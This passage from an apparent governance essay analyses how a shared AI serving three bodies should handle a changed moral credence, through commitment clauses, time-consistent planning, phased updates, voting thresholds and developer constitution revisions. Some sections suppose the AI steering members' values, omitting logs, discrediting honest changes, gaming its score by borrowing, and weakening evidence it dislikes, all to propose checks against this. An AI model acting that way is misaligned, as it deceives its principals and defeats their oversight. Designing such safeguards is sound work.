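Withdrawal also differs from the medical case, where a competent patient can revoke her directive without asking anyone. If A could withdraw and have its new credence count at once, B and C would lose the protection they had agreed to exactly when they needed it. Under paragraph 9, A can withdraw from its own promise but must then persuade the others to accept any change.

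### An AI that is both crew and siren

Homer's sailors cannot hear the song, and Spinoza's judges are separate from the king they may have to disobey. A shared AI, by contrast, would enforce the earlier commitment and might also cause the changes of mind that the commitment guards against. If it decided which changes to refuse, it could accept the ones it had caused and report the rest as suspicious. Paragraph 4 therefore lets the AI only apply the assessor's figure. A separate system should record its logs, since the AI could otherwise leave out the conversations that mattered.

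The AI could also use the clause against members who change their minds through honest reflection. If it would score better with A staying at 0.80, it could present the best case for wildlife to A's members itself, so that anyone the argument convinced would seem to have been unduly influenced. The assessor could still find that the new view was the members' own, and paragraph 7 limits the delay to a year, but the AI would benefit from that delay.

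The three bodies should adopt the clause before they start relying on the AI's advice, when it has had no chance to argue against it. An AI that had already won their trust could make the clause seem unnecessary. Elster observes that the people who most need to bind themselves may be the least willing to do it, and he concludes that founders may guard against sudden passions but seldom against permanent ones. In Bulgaria, where anti-Turkish feeling was strong, the 1991 constitution gave minorities the weakest protection among the new constitutions of Eastern Europe.

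The bodies could forbid the AI ever to discuss with their members how to weigh health against wildlife. This would aim to prevent members from changing their minds, rather than prevent the AI from acting on the change. Elster draws a similar distinction between preventing a change of desire, as when someone refuses a first cigarette, and preventing action on the new desire. A permanent ban would reduce the need to trace the AI's influence on members' values, although the AI could still affect those values through its other work. But members would miss arguments they might have been glad to hear, including the one about animals and infants that none of them could answer.

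## Keeping long-term plans consistent when the weights change

Even if B, C and an independent assessor all accept A's new credence, the AI may be partway through projects it chose under the old one. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if people choose it as best at the start but would no longer choose it when its later steps arrive, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Robert Strotz wrote the classic treatment in the 1950s.

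A shared AI's plans can become inconsistent in two ways. The weights may change midway, as when A's credence falls and health's seats drop from 57 to 47. A completely unexpected change would count as new information rather than inconsistency, but bodies that review their credences regularly should expect some change. Or the weights may stay fixed while the principals differ in patience, meaning how much less they value a benefit if they have to wait for it.

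### Principals with unequal patience

A discount factor is the number by which someone multiplies the value of a benefit for each period of waiting. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household of two people, Constantine with a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience with one of 0.8. Each makes consistent plans alone. They enjoy everything together and choose the option with the larger total utility.

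They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow's is worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the earlier one is worth 5 + 8 = 13 and the later one 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But when the day comes, the options are again worth 20 and 19.5, so they drop the plan and take the 10.

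This happens because the pair's joint discount factor isn't constant. Averaged across the two, a benefit keeps 65% of its value after one day and 44.5% after two, so it loses 35% on the first day and about 32% of the remainder on the second. By then Constantine has discounted most of the benefit, so Patience's view counts for more. The pair therefore plans the distant future almost as Patience would, but gives Constantine's impatience full weight in today's choices.

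Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem is not limited to adding up utilities. Suppose the members of a group are each consistent but have different discount factors. Any method of combining their utilities will then be time-inconsistent if it prefers one plan to another whenever every member does, unless it follows a single member and ignores the rest. Such groups must either find a way to commit themselves or expect to reverse some of their plans. Voting doesn't solve this for a moral parliament, because voting rules that respect unanimity and have no dictator produce cycles unless the range of possible plans is very narrow.

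### Weights that move by a set rule

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that a group can be time consistent if its weights can change. They distinguish three properties. Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. Time invariance means that the group ranks the options ahead of it by the same rule at every date. Stationarity means that delaying two options equally never changes which one the group prefers.

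Any two of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third. A group whose members differ in patience can't be stationary, so it must also give up either invariance or consistency. Jackson and Yariv assume invariance and lose consistency, but a group could instead stay consistent by letting its rule depend on the date.

Millner and Heal's rule multiplies each member's weight by that member's own discount factor every period. After t periods, a member's weight is proportional to w × β^t, where w is the starting weight and β the discount factor. Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, which after one day become 0.385 and 0.615. Waiting is then worth 15 × (0.385 × 0.5 + 0.615 × 0.8) = 10.27, which is more than the 10 they could take that day, so they wait as planned.

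The rule keeps the discounts in the original plan, which already counted Constantine's enjoyment on the second day at half its value and Patience's at 0.8, so it adds no new penalty for his impatience. Millner and Heal show that it is equivalent to keeping the weights constant and judging each person's life as a whole from the starting date. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same changes in weights from a group that saves and shares its consumption efficiently, so the rule has a justification beyond restoring consistency. Ma (2023), in a correction published under the same title as Millner and Heal's paper, shows by an example that their rule is sufficient for consistency but not necessary without a further assumption.

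The evidence on how real groups behave is mixed. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the choosers favoured the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal object that these were one-off choices between fixed plans. Nobody received the first instalment of a plan and then decided whether to continue, so the experiments tested stationarity, not consistency. They also point to a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for weights that move by the rule.

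They argue for consistency with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune from a cousin they never met, and a planner gives each an equal share. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returned then would see two sisters with equal claims and unequal savings, and would give some of Bertha's money to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. An AI that reapplied the original formula and weights every January would treat patient principals the same way.

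The rule can shift a lot of influence over a long agreement. Suppose the three bodies use Harsanyi's weighted sum, A discounts each year by a factor of 0.90 and C by 0.98, and A starts with two and a half times C's weight. After ten years the two count almost equally, and after twenty C counts more than twice as much as A. Small differences compound, as they do with the weights that Critch and Russell tie to successful predictions, so A should see these figures before it signs.

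Millner and Heal imagine a nation with a huge oil deposit, where the citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract. They think time invariance describes such a nation better, because each generation decides afresh and past ones have no voice, but they do not claim that nations ought to decide this way. The three bodies fall somewhere between the twins and the nation, since they last but their members change. Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, finds a related conflict even among equally patient people. A society can't always respect unanimity, remain consistent and reduce inequality regardless of how the inequality arose, all at the same time.

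None of this helps with A's change of mind, because nobody could have calculated at signing that A's credence would fall to 0.6. Millner and Heal's rule changes the weights only by amounts that everyone can calculate then, from discount factors that stay the same.

### A hospital begun and abandoned

Suppose the bodies set aside a separate fund for a hospital or for wildlife, with 10 units to spend this year and 90 next year. The hospital costs the full amount in both years, and yields 90 health points if the AI finishes it and none otherwise. Each unit spent on wildlife yields one wildlife point. A body with credence c in the health-first view values an outcome at c times the health points plus (1 − c) times the wildlife points, and the AI maximises the weighted sum.

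At weights of 57:43, the hospital is worth 0.57 × 90 = 51.3 and wildlife is worth 0.43 × 100 = 43, so the AI spends the first 10 units on foundations. A's credence then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the weights move to 47:53. Finishing the hospital is now worth 0.47 × 90 = 42.3, while spending the remaining 90 units on wildlife is worth 0.53 × 90 = 47.7. The AI abandons the hospital and ends up with 90 wildlife points, 10 fewer than if it had never started building.

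Each body is worse off, by both its old values and its new ones, than if the AI had chosen wildlife from the beginning. Yet each of the AI's decisions was correct by the weights in force at the time. This loss occurs only if health's share starts above about 0.53, high enough to start the hospital, and later drops below 0.50, too low to finish it. In this example, the share drops below 0.50 as soon as A's credence falls below 0.66.

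### Ignoring, foreseeing or committing

The table compares an AI that ignores the coming change, one that foresees it and never starts the hospital, and one that commits to finishing whatever it starts.

| What the AI does | Result | A, by its new values | B | C | Joint value at 57:43 | Joint value at 47:53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | 90 wildlife | 36 | 45 | 81 | 38.7 | 47.7 |
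| Foresees it and never starts | 100 wildlife | 40 | 50 | 90 | 43.0 | 53.0 |
| Commits to finish | 90 health | 54 | 45 | 9 | 51.3 | 42.3 |

In every column, ignoring the change is worse than never starting. Choosing between never starting and committing is harder, because the old weights favour the hospital and the new ones favour wildlife. A prefers the finished hospital even by its new values, so by changing its mind it loses a project it still wants. Most of the pressure to stop comes from C.

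The AI that foresees the change follows what Strotz called consistent planning. Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, describe this as choosing the best action today from among the plans that no later self will overturn. In practice the AI would have only an estimate of how likely the change is. Judged by the signing weights, starting without a commitment is worth 51.3 if the weights stay the same and 38.7 if they change, so the AI should start unless it thinks the change is at least 66% likely.

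Foresight has two drawbacks. An AI that declines to build the hospital because it predicts A's change of mind is acting on values that A doesn't yet hold, and A's members, who are still at 0.8, could fairly object. Expecting plans to fail can also make people give up on them. In Deng and colleagues' model of when a group should stop a process, stopping immediately is always one of the plans that no later self would overturn. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a forum post, describes a person who doesn't bother to commit because they have often given in to temptation and expect to do so again. It cites models in which people escape this pattern by building a reputation for keeping their word. Similarly, three bodies that had seen several projects cancelled might stop proposing long ones, and a record of finished projects would make the next one easier to start.

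The case for commitment is that it serves the values everyone held when they signed. The usual objection is that it favours the earliest selves over later ones. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, find that the first self's plan can also satisfy a standard that counts every later self, provided the number of selves exceeds a threshold, which can be as low as three. Their result is about people with dynamically inconsistent preferences, so it supports commitment more strongly when principals differ in patience than when their values change. It doesn't help C, which gets 9 from the finished hospital and would have had 90 from wildlife.

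### One treat and two children

The economist Mark Machina's best-known example is a case against the view that the AI should ignore the past and consider only what the remaining 90 units can buy. In Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving it to either. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

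If the mother considered only what could still happen, Benjamin would be right, and she would keep tossing for ever. Machina's critics argue that people with preferences like hers will contradict themselves over time. He replies that this assumes what the economist Peter Hammond calls consequentialism, the view that only outcomes that are still possible matter to a decision. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences (1990)* calls Machina's argument "quite compelling". *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability (2018)* considers another objection, that people with such preferences sometimes end up badly off by their own standards, and argues that this doesn't prove they are irrational.

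The three bodies could be in the mother's position. Suppose they had drawn lots for the fund, with a 57% chance for the hospital and a 43% chance for wildlife, and the hospital had won. If C asked for a second draw, A could reply that C had already had its chance. A could give the same reply even if the weights had since moved to 47:53, because A would have had no claim on the money if wildlife had won and A's credence had then risen to 1.0. The AI would be right to finish the hospital, though finishing it would look like a mistake to anyone who considered only the remaining 90 units.

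The 10 units already spent are no reason to finish the hospital, because the AI can't recover them either way. It matters whether the other side received something for accepting the hospital, such as a fair chance of winning or a concession on another project, because cancelling would then take back one half of an exchange. If the AI chose the hospital only because it scored higher that year, there is no exchange to honour, and the case for finishing has to rest on avoiding waste.

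Not everyone reasons like the mother. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects most commonly chose the option with fair chances before a lottery, then switched to the option with the fairer outcome once they knew the result. If the switch were a lapse, people who foresaw it should want to commit in advance to their first choice. The experiment also examined subjects' demand for commitment and the plans they made in advance, and found strong support for the view that they were consistent but cared about more than outcomes. A body that asks for a second draw may therefore be sincere and not confused. The bodies should settle beforehand whether a draw is final.

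### Governments that expect to lose office

People in power who foresee a change can also be led to limit what their successors can do. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, list changes of governing party among the causes of time inconsistency and cite two well-known models. In Persson and Svensson's (1989) model, a government that wants low spending expects its successor to want more, so it borrows more than it otherwise would, and the debt leaves the successor with less to spend. In Alesina and Tabellini's (1990) model, two parties that prefer different public goods take turns in office. Each borrows too much because it can spend the money now on the goods it prefers, while its rival may decide how later money is spent. The more the parties' preferences differ, and the likelier the government is to lose office, the more it borrows.

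These parties never change their values, but an AI that expects new weights can have the same motive. Suppose the developers score two years of ordinary spending by today's credences and let the AI borrow against next year's budget. Each unit it spends this year at 57–43 adds 0.505 to its score, while each unit it spends next year at 47–53 adds only 0.495, so it gains by borrowing at any interest rate below 2%. If it expected health's share to fall to 0.30 rather than 0.47, it would gain at any rate below 17%.

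Scoring each year separately protects against steering but would make this worse, because an AI scored only on this year's work would borrow as much as it could. The bodies therefore need to set the borrowing limit themselves, and should count any contract that commits a later budget as borrowing.

### Finishing what the AI has started

The simplest remedy is to protect projects, so that the AI finishes whatever it has started. In the hospital case, finishing scores 42.3 under the new weights instead of 47.7, a loss of 5.4 points. Protection can also be used strategically, as the turnover models describe. If each hospital needs only 10 units to start, a body that expected health's share to fall could press the AI to start ten of them with one year's budget of 100. This would commit another 900 units, or nine years of budget, before the weights changed. A cap on the share of future budgets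 that protected projects can claim would prevent this. Protection should also end after a very large change in weights. If health's share fell to 0.20, for example, finishing the hospital would be worth 18, while spending the same money on wildlife would be worth 72.

Paying more up front can remove some of the need for protection. With the weights at 47:53, the AI will finish the hospital if less than about 80 units remain to be paid, so it would have done so if the first payment had been 21 units instead of 10. But paying early wastes more money if the weights move further or the project turns out badly, and it gives a temporary majority another way to bind its successors.

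A better method, where the project allows it, is to commit in stages that are each useful alone. Suppose the AI could build ten clinics instead, each costing 10 units and yielding 9 health points. If the weights changed after the first clinic, the AI would end up with 9 health points and 90 wildlife points, worth 43.8 at the old weights (slightly more than never starting) and 51.9 at the new ones (slightly less). Little is lost, and nobody has had to predict A's change of mind. Some projects, such as bridges, can't be divided like this because they are useless until finished.

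Compensation suits cases where cancelling would help one side a great deal. If C added 45 units of its own money to the wildlife work, the total would be 135 wildlife points. Under A's new values these are worth 54, the same as A would have got from the hospital. C values the extra 90 wildlife points at 81 and the lost hospital at 9, so it may well be willing to pay the 45. A would need to check that C wasn't already going to spend that money on wildlife, because then C would be giving up nothing.

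Finally, new weights could apply only to new decisions, so that the AI judges the hospital by the 57:43 under which it began and next year's other spending by 47:53. Unlike simple protection, this still lets the AI respond to bad news. If the cost of finishing the hospital rose from 90 to 120, its weighted cost would be 51.6 and its weighted benefit 51.3 under the original weights, so the AI would stop. I think this is the best general rule for projects that the bodies can't divide, because the AI can stop a project whose prospects have worsened without abandoning one just because the weights have changed.

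Keeping the old weights for existing projects has a drawback that grows as those projects accumulate. Under the old weights, which still apply to the hospital, the AI would give up as many as 1.33 wildlife points to gain one health point. Under the new weights, it would give up a health point elsewhere to gain as little as 0.89 of a wildlife point. If it made both trades, it could lose 0.44 wildlife points with no gain in health. The three bodies can limit this loss by reserving the old weights for large commitments and letting the AI propose swaps between projects that all three prefer.

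They will also need to agree on what counts as a new decision. C could argue that each year's payment for the hospital is a new decision, while A could argue that a new wing is part of the old project. When the AI starts a project, the record should list every payment the project will need and the result it should produce, so that anything not on the list is decided under the current weights.

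## Setting the pace of updates and who must approve them

Once an assessor accepts A's new credence, the three bodies must still decide how fast the AI should move towards it and who must consent. A slow update leaves time to reverse a mistake, but it also keeps the AI working for values A no longer holds.

### What a lagging AI does to its users

Delay can also change the users themselves, according to the July 2026 model of personal AI assistants that Tomašev and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. At each step an assistant moves M, its picture of the user's values, a fraction λ of the way towards V, the user's current values:

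new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

Suppose the assistant's picture has A's members at 0.80, but their values have moved to 0.60. With λ at 0.1, the picture moves only a tenth of the way, to 0.78. At the same step, the assistant pulls the members back towards its picture with strength α, while their own experience pulls them with strength w towards E, the values that would serve them best in present circumstances.

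If E moves steadily, by v at each step, users end up a constant distance behind it. Tomašev and colleagues derive this lag as

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

At the model's default settings, with α and λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, users trail by 40 steps' worth of change. They would trail by 20 without the AI's influence, and raising α, the strength of that influence, to 0.5 makes them trail by 120. Raising λ to 0.5 as well, so that the AI's picture of users updates faster, brings this back down to 40. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that in their model, any fixed amount of influence increases the combined error of users and assistants, and more influence increases it further.

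To study sudden shocks, they simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, moved E by 0.8 in a random direction, and timed how long average utility took to return to 90% of its old level. Recovery took longer when the AI had more influence, and recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After a larger shock of 1.5, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 stayed badly adapted.

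Tomašev and colleagues call this lock-in, but they prove that the basic system always recovers from a single shock, so the users recover very slowly rather than staying stuck forever. Under the model's equations and default settings, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without the AI's influence, every 32 steps with α at 0.1, and every 89 steps with α at 0.5.

The strongly influenced users also kept using their assistants throughout. In the model, people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even if both are out of date about the world. A's members might be content with an AI whose record of their values is years old, so the bodies should hold reviews on fixed dates rather than wait for complaints.

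Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the AI's influence while users are falling behind and speeding up its learning at the same time. Weakening the influence alone is not enough, because the AI's picture of users does not change and pulls them back once the influence returns. An AI that kept silent about health and wildlife for a year, then resumed its advice from a record of 0.80, would pull A back in the same way. The bodies should update the record before the silence ends.

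The model assumes that E is the right direction of change, so it would count quick adaptation to cruelty as a success if circumstances rewarded cruelty. Tomašev and colleagues admit this, and note that an anchor in the past could protect people against harmful shifts. Their remedy also depends on the distance between V and E, which nobody can observe. The model also assumes that every user's assistant has the same settings, that nobody hardens a view when challenged, and that no new generation replaces the old one.

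The assistant in the basic model also has no aim of its own and pulls users only towards their past. Fast learning can therefore remove the pull completely, because an always-current picture of users does not pull them back. It would be a poor safeguard against an AI that gains by steering its principals, since whatever the AI persuaded them of would take effect at once.

The three bodies can avoid most of this conflict, because lock-in requires both an outdated record and an AI that uses it to influence people. If the AI does not advise members on how to weigh health against wildlife, a slow update does little more than delay money.

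### Closing a quarter of the gap

Suppose the AI closes a quarter of the remaining gap at each yearly review. Health's funding then falls from 57 towards 47, reaching 54.5, 52.6 and 51.2 after the first three reviews. After eight reviews it is still about 1 unit too high.

This lag lowers the Nash product below what the best split for the bodies' true credences would give. If A's credence really is 0.6, leaving health at 57 lowers the product by 2.0% every year. Closing a quarter of the remaining gap each year lowers it by 1.1% in the first year, 0.6% in the second and 0.4% in the third, and the losses over all years add up to about 2.6% of one year's product.

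The loss from following noise recurs for as long as the polls are noisy. If A's credence has not changed but its polls typically miss by 0.1, an AI that follows each poll fully misplaces about 5 units every year, which lowers the product by 0.5% on average. Closing only a quarter of the gap blends each poll with the earlier ones, so the typical error falls to 1.9 units and the loss to less than 0.1%. This improvement of a little over 0.4% a year outweighs the loss from lag only if real changes as large as A's happen less than about once in six years.

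More accurate polls remove most of the reason to update slowly. A random poll of 1,000 members has a typical error of 0.013, and the benefit of updating slowly is then so small that it would take more than 300 years to make up for the loss from one lagged update. A body with thousands of members should therefore run a larger poll instead of updating slowly, while partial updates suit a board of nine.

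The bodies may have other reasons to go slowly, such as C's leases or the chance that a persuaded view will fade. Fixed steps serve these purposes better than closing a quarter of the gap each time. If health's money falls by 2.5 units a year, to 54.5, 52, 49.5 and then 47 in the fourth year, C knows when its money will arrive. Health would receive 15 units more in total than under an immediate change, compared with 30 more if the AI closed a quarter of the gap each time.

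Reviews should also fall at the end of a full budget cycle. Klassen and colleagues distinguish scores that count only the end result, scores taken at regular intervals and scores taken at every step. In their example, a robot that delivers goods in rounds seems to neglect some people until it completes a round. Similarly, if the AI pays for wetland work in spring and clinics in autumn, it would seem to neglect health in a June review.

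### Votes, vetoes and an assessor

The bodies could require unanimity for each update or accept a supermajority. The next table shows what would happen to three updates if each body voted for whichever split gave it more utility by its current values.

| Who must agree | A falls to 0.6 (57 to 47) | A rises to 1.0 (57 to 67) | A falls to 0.4 (57 to 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bodies | A blocks it | B and C block it | B blocks it |
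| Any two bodies | B and C pass it | B and C block it | A and C pass it |
| Two-thirds of the bargaining weight | A blocks it, since B and C hold only half | B and C block it | A and C pass it, with 0.7 |

Requiring unanimity protects each body, but it blocks all three updates unless someone pays for consent. If any two bodies can decide, then when A changes its mind, B and C can enforce the update if it costs A money and refuse it if it would help A. Counting votes by bargaining weight gives A a veto on every update, because B and C together never hold the two-thirds of the votes needed to pass one.

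None of these votes depends on whether A's members really changed their minds or an AI talked them into it. An independent assessor can investigate that question, but has no standing to decide what B should give up for A's sake. All three bodies would do best to adopt the formula for updates at signing, have the assessor apply it to each claim, and require their unanimous consent for anything outside it, such as a new purpose or new weights. The assessor can still make mistakes, so each body should have one appeal to a second assessor.

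### Voting rules that survive their own vote

The bodies also need a rule for changing their rules. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a constitution self-stable if a society would not vote to change it under the constitution's own rules. In their model, a voting rule is the number of votes that a change needs. Voters choose this number before they know what the proposals will be, knowing only how likely each voter is to favour a change.

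*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) presents simple majority as the only stable rule when one threshold governs everything. This holds only if all voters are equally likely to want change. Then even very conservative voters prefer that rule, because each is more likely to be in the larger group, whichever way a vote splits.

When voters differ, there may be no stable rule. Barberà and Jackson describe five voters who use the same vote threshold to make changes and to amend the threshold itself. Three of them favour a change with probability 1/2, one with probability 3/8 and one with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the threshold is four, the first four voters will lower it to three. If it is three, the first three will lower it to two. If it is two, the last two can raise it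 again. All five would abandon a threshold of one or five.

A separate, stricter rule for amendments can solve the problem. Barberà and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary business, combined with unanimity for amendments, is self-stable in every society, because at least one voter always doesn't want the ordinary threshold raised and at least one doesn't want it lowered. A two-thirds rule for amendments can fail. In their example, 11 of 16 voters, enough to amend the ordinary threshold, would lower it from nine votes to six.

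A strict voting threshold is easy to overturn if a lower threshold is enough to amend it. California used to require two-thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, a proposition to lower it to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote.

With three equal voters, a two-out-of-three rule is always self-stable, even when it governs its own amendment. A voter would want to let one vote suffice only if, when exactly one voter wants a change, it is more likely than not to be that voter. This can be true of only one voter at a time, so that voter could never get the second vote needed to change the rule. The same reasoning rules out a move to unanimity.

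But A, B and C aren't equal voters, and Barberà and Jackson leave unequal weights to further research. They also don't claim that a stable rule is a good one. A two-out-of-three rule is stable here, but it lets B and C outvote A every time. Requiring unanimity for amendments is safer for principals who signed as separate parties.

Barberà and Jackson also explain why the bodies must settle the approval rule early. Once voters know which side of a proposal they are on, the side that would win under the current voting rule can also vote to keep that rule. If A has already reported 0.6, any debate about how to approve updates becomes a debate about that one update.

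*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* also reports Koray's bleaker theorem that, with three or more options, dictatorship is the only rule that always selects itself over rival rules, treats the options alike and respects unanimity. Barberà and Jackson avoid this result partly because they require only that no rival defeat the rule already in force.

### Trial periods, rollback and expiry

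A trial period can show whether A's members keep their new values after seeing what they lead to, though not whether those values are right. Some members may reconsider when a clinic closes, for example. The first year of a phased update can serve as the trial if the AI signs no contracts that year that depend on the later steps, and if an independent pollster questions A's members again at the end of the year.

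Rollback means returning to the last accepted credence when the approval turns out to rest on a mistake, such as missing logs or a badly drawn sample. It requires the bodies to keep every earlier version of the record, with the evidence for each change. Rollback does not return money that has already moved. Two years at 47 would move 20 units from health to wildlife, while two years of fixed steps would move 7.5. The bodies should decide at signing whether the side that gained must repay, and it seems fair to require this only if that side caused the mistake.

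Any one body should be able to request a rollback, because a mistake may hurt only one of them. But C could use such requests to delay every increase in health funding. The AI should therefore keep following the current schedule while the assessor considers a request, unless the assessor finds early signs that someone tampered with the evidence.

Every accepted credence should also expire, perhaps five years after approval. Expiry forces a new measurement even if nobody reports a change, which is the only way to notice an AI that has kept A's members at 0.80 when they would otherwise have moved. If the split automatically returned to 57 on expiry, A would gain by delaying the new poll, and if it stayed at 47, C would. An independent pollster should therefore run the poll before the old figure expires, on a date that no one can change.

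### What the AI may contribute

The AI can recompute the seats, list the projects that an update would affect and estimate what each split would achieve. It should not recommend a decision. If the developers score it by the formula agreed at signing, it scores higher when A's old credence is kept, so it has a reason to make the evidence for the change look weak.

The assessor should ask for material that people can check, such as raw poll counts, complete logs from a separate system and arithmetic short enough to do by hand. The assessor's estimate of how much of a change is A's own must come from a person who can explain it, because members would find it hard to argue with a precise figure from the AI.

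Bachmann and colleagues have a similar worry about AI development. They argue that people should decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that technical arguments do not override public input. For A, B and C, this means the AI may calculate the effects of new bargaining weights but shouldn't propose the weights itself.

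### How developers revise their own documents

AI companies already revise published statements of what their models should do. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution that describes the values and behaviour it wants from them, according to *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude on the web page for *Claude's Constitution*.

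*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges external reviewers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, and describes the text as a continuous work in progress. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the experts' fields included law and psychology.

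OpenAI has published and revised its Model Spec since 2024. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process for changing individual parts of the Spec in response to feedback and experience with deployed models. To prepare for broader public input, OpenAI has also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Spec. The company adopted some changes where they disagreed.

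These companies consult people but decide themselves which suggestions to adopt, so the people they consult have no veto like B's and C's. It is unclear whether either company tests how much its own models shaped the opinions it collects. Expert reviews and surveys cannot separate the views people would have held anyway from those they picked up from a chatbot.

Tomašev and colleagues' model shows why this could matter. In one extension, a developer trains every assistant partly towards a fixed set of values. This pull continues even after the world stops changing, whereas the pull of a stale picture fades. If the assistant gives the developer's values the same weight as the user's, and the other settings stay at their defaults, users settle halfway between the developer's values and the values that suit their circumstances. A survey of those users would then find more agreement with the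 developer's values than if the assistants had not been trained towards them.

Nobody has measured such a pull in real users, and it may not have contributed to the agreement OpenAI found. A developer could look for it by comparing respondents who use its models with respondents who never have. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points. But people choose whether to use a chatbot, so the developer would need to withhold the models from a randomly chosen group to show that they caused any difference.

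### One update from claim to decision

The following checklist covers the whole process for handling A's change of mind. It applies if the bodies adopted the update formula and the advance clause at signing.

| Step | Who acts | Result in A's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the change | A | A reports 0.60 instead of 0.80, and the AI keeps health at 57 |
| 2. Identify the cause | B and C | A chooses 60–40 on the facts assumed at signing, and also for money entirely its own, so neither a new belief nor new power explains the change |
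| 3. Repeat the poll | Independent pollster | A's answers agree on the same day and at a third measurement months later |
| 4. Estimate natural drift | Assessor | 200 held-out members stand at 0.75, so the AI caused about 0.15 of the fall, more than the 0.06 margin of error |
| 5. Judge the AI's part | Assessor | Logs and interviews suggest that two-thirds of the 0.15 is A's own |
| 6. Work out the seats | AI, with the assessor checking | A's credence is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, and health's share is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.17 = 0.495 |
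| 7. Look for other changes | All three bodies | The weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, B and C have had the same offer of help with reflection, and the half-built hospital keeps its old weights |
| 8. Approve | Assessor | Health's new level is 49.5, with no further vote |
| 9. Phase in | AI | Health gets 55.1 in the first year, and is due to get 53.3, 51.4 and 49.5 in the next three |
| 10. Review the trial year | Pollster and assessor | After a year without the AI's advice on the subject, A's members still report 0.60, so the new level becomes 47 and the remaining steps become 52.4, 49.7 and 47 |
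| 11. File the record | Independent office | The office keeps every earlier version and sets a new poll for five years after approval |

The bodies are most likely to dispute the two-thirds in step 5, since it determines where health ends up between 47 and 54.5. In the first year, though, the difference is only between 56.4 and 54.5, so the AI can start with the assessor's figure while a second assessor hears an appeal.
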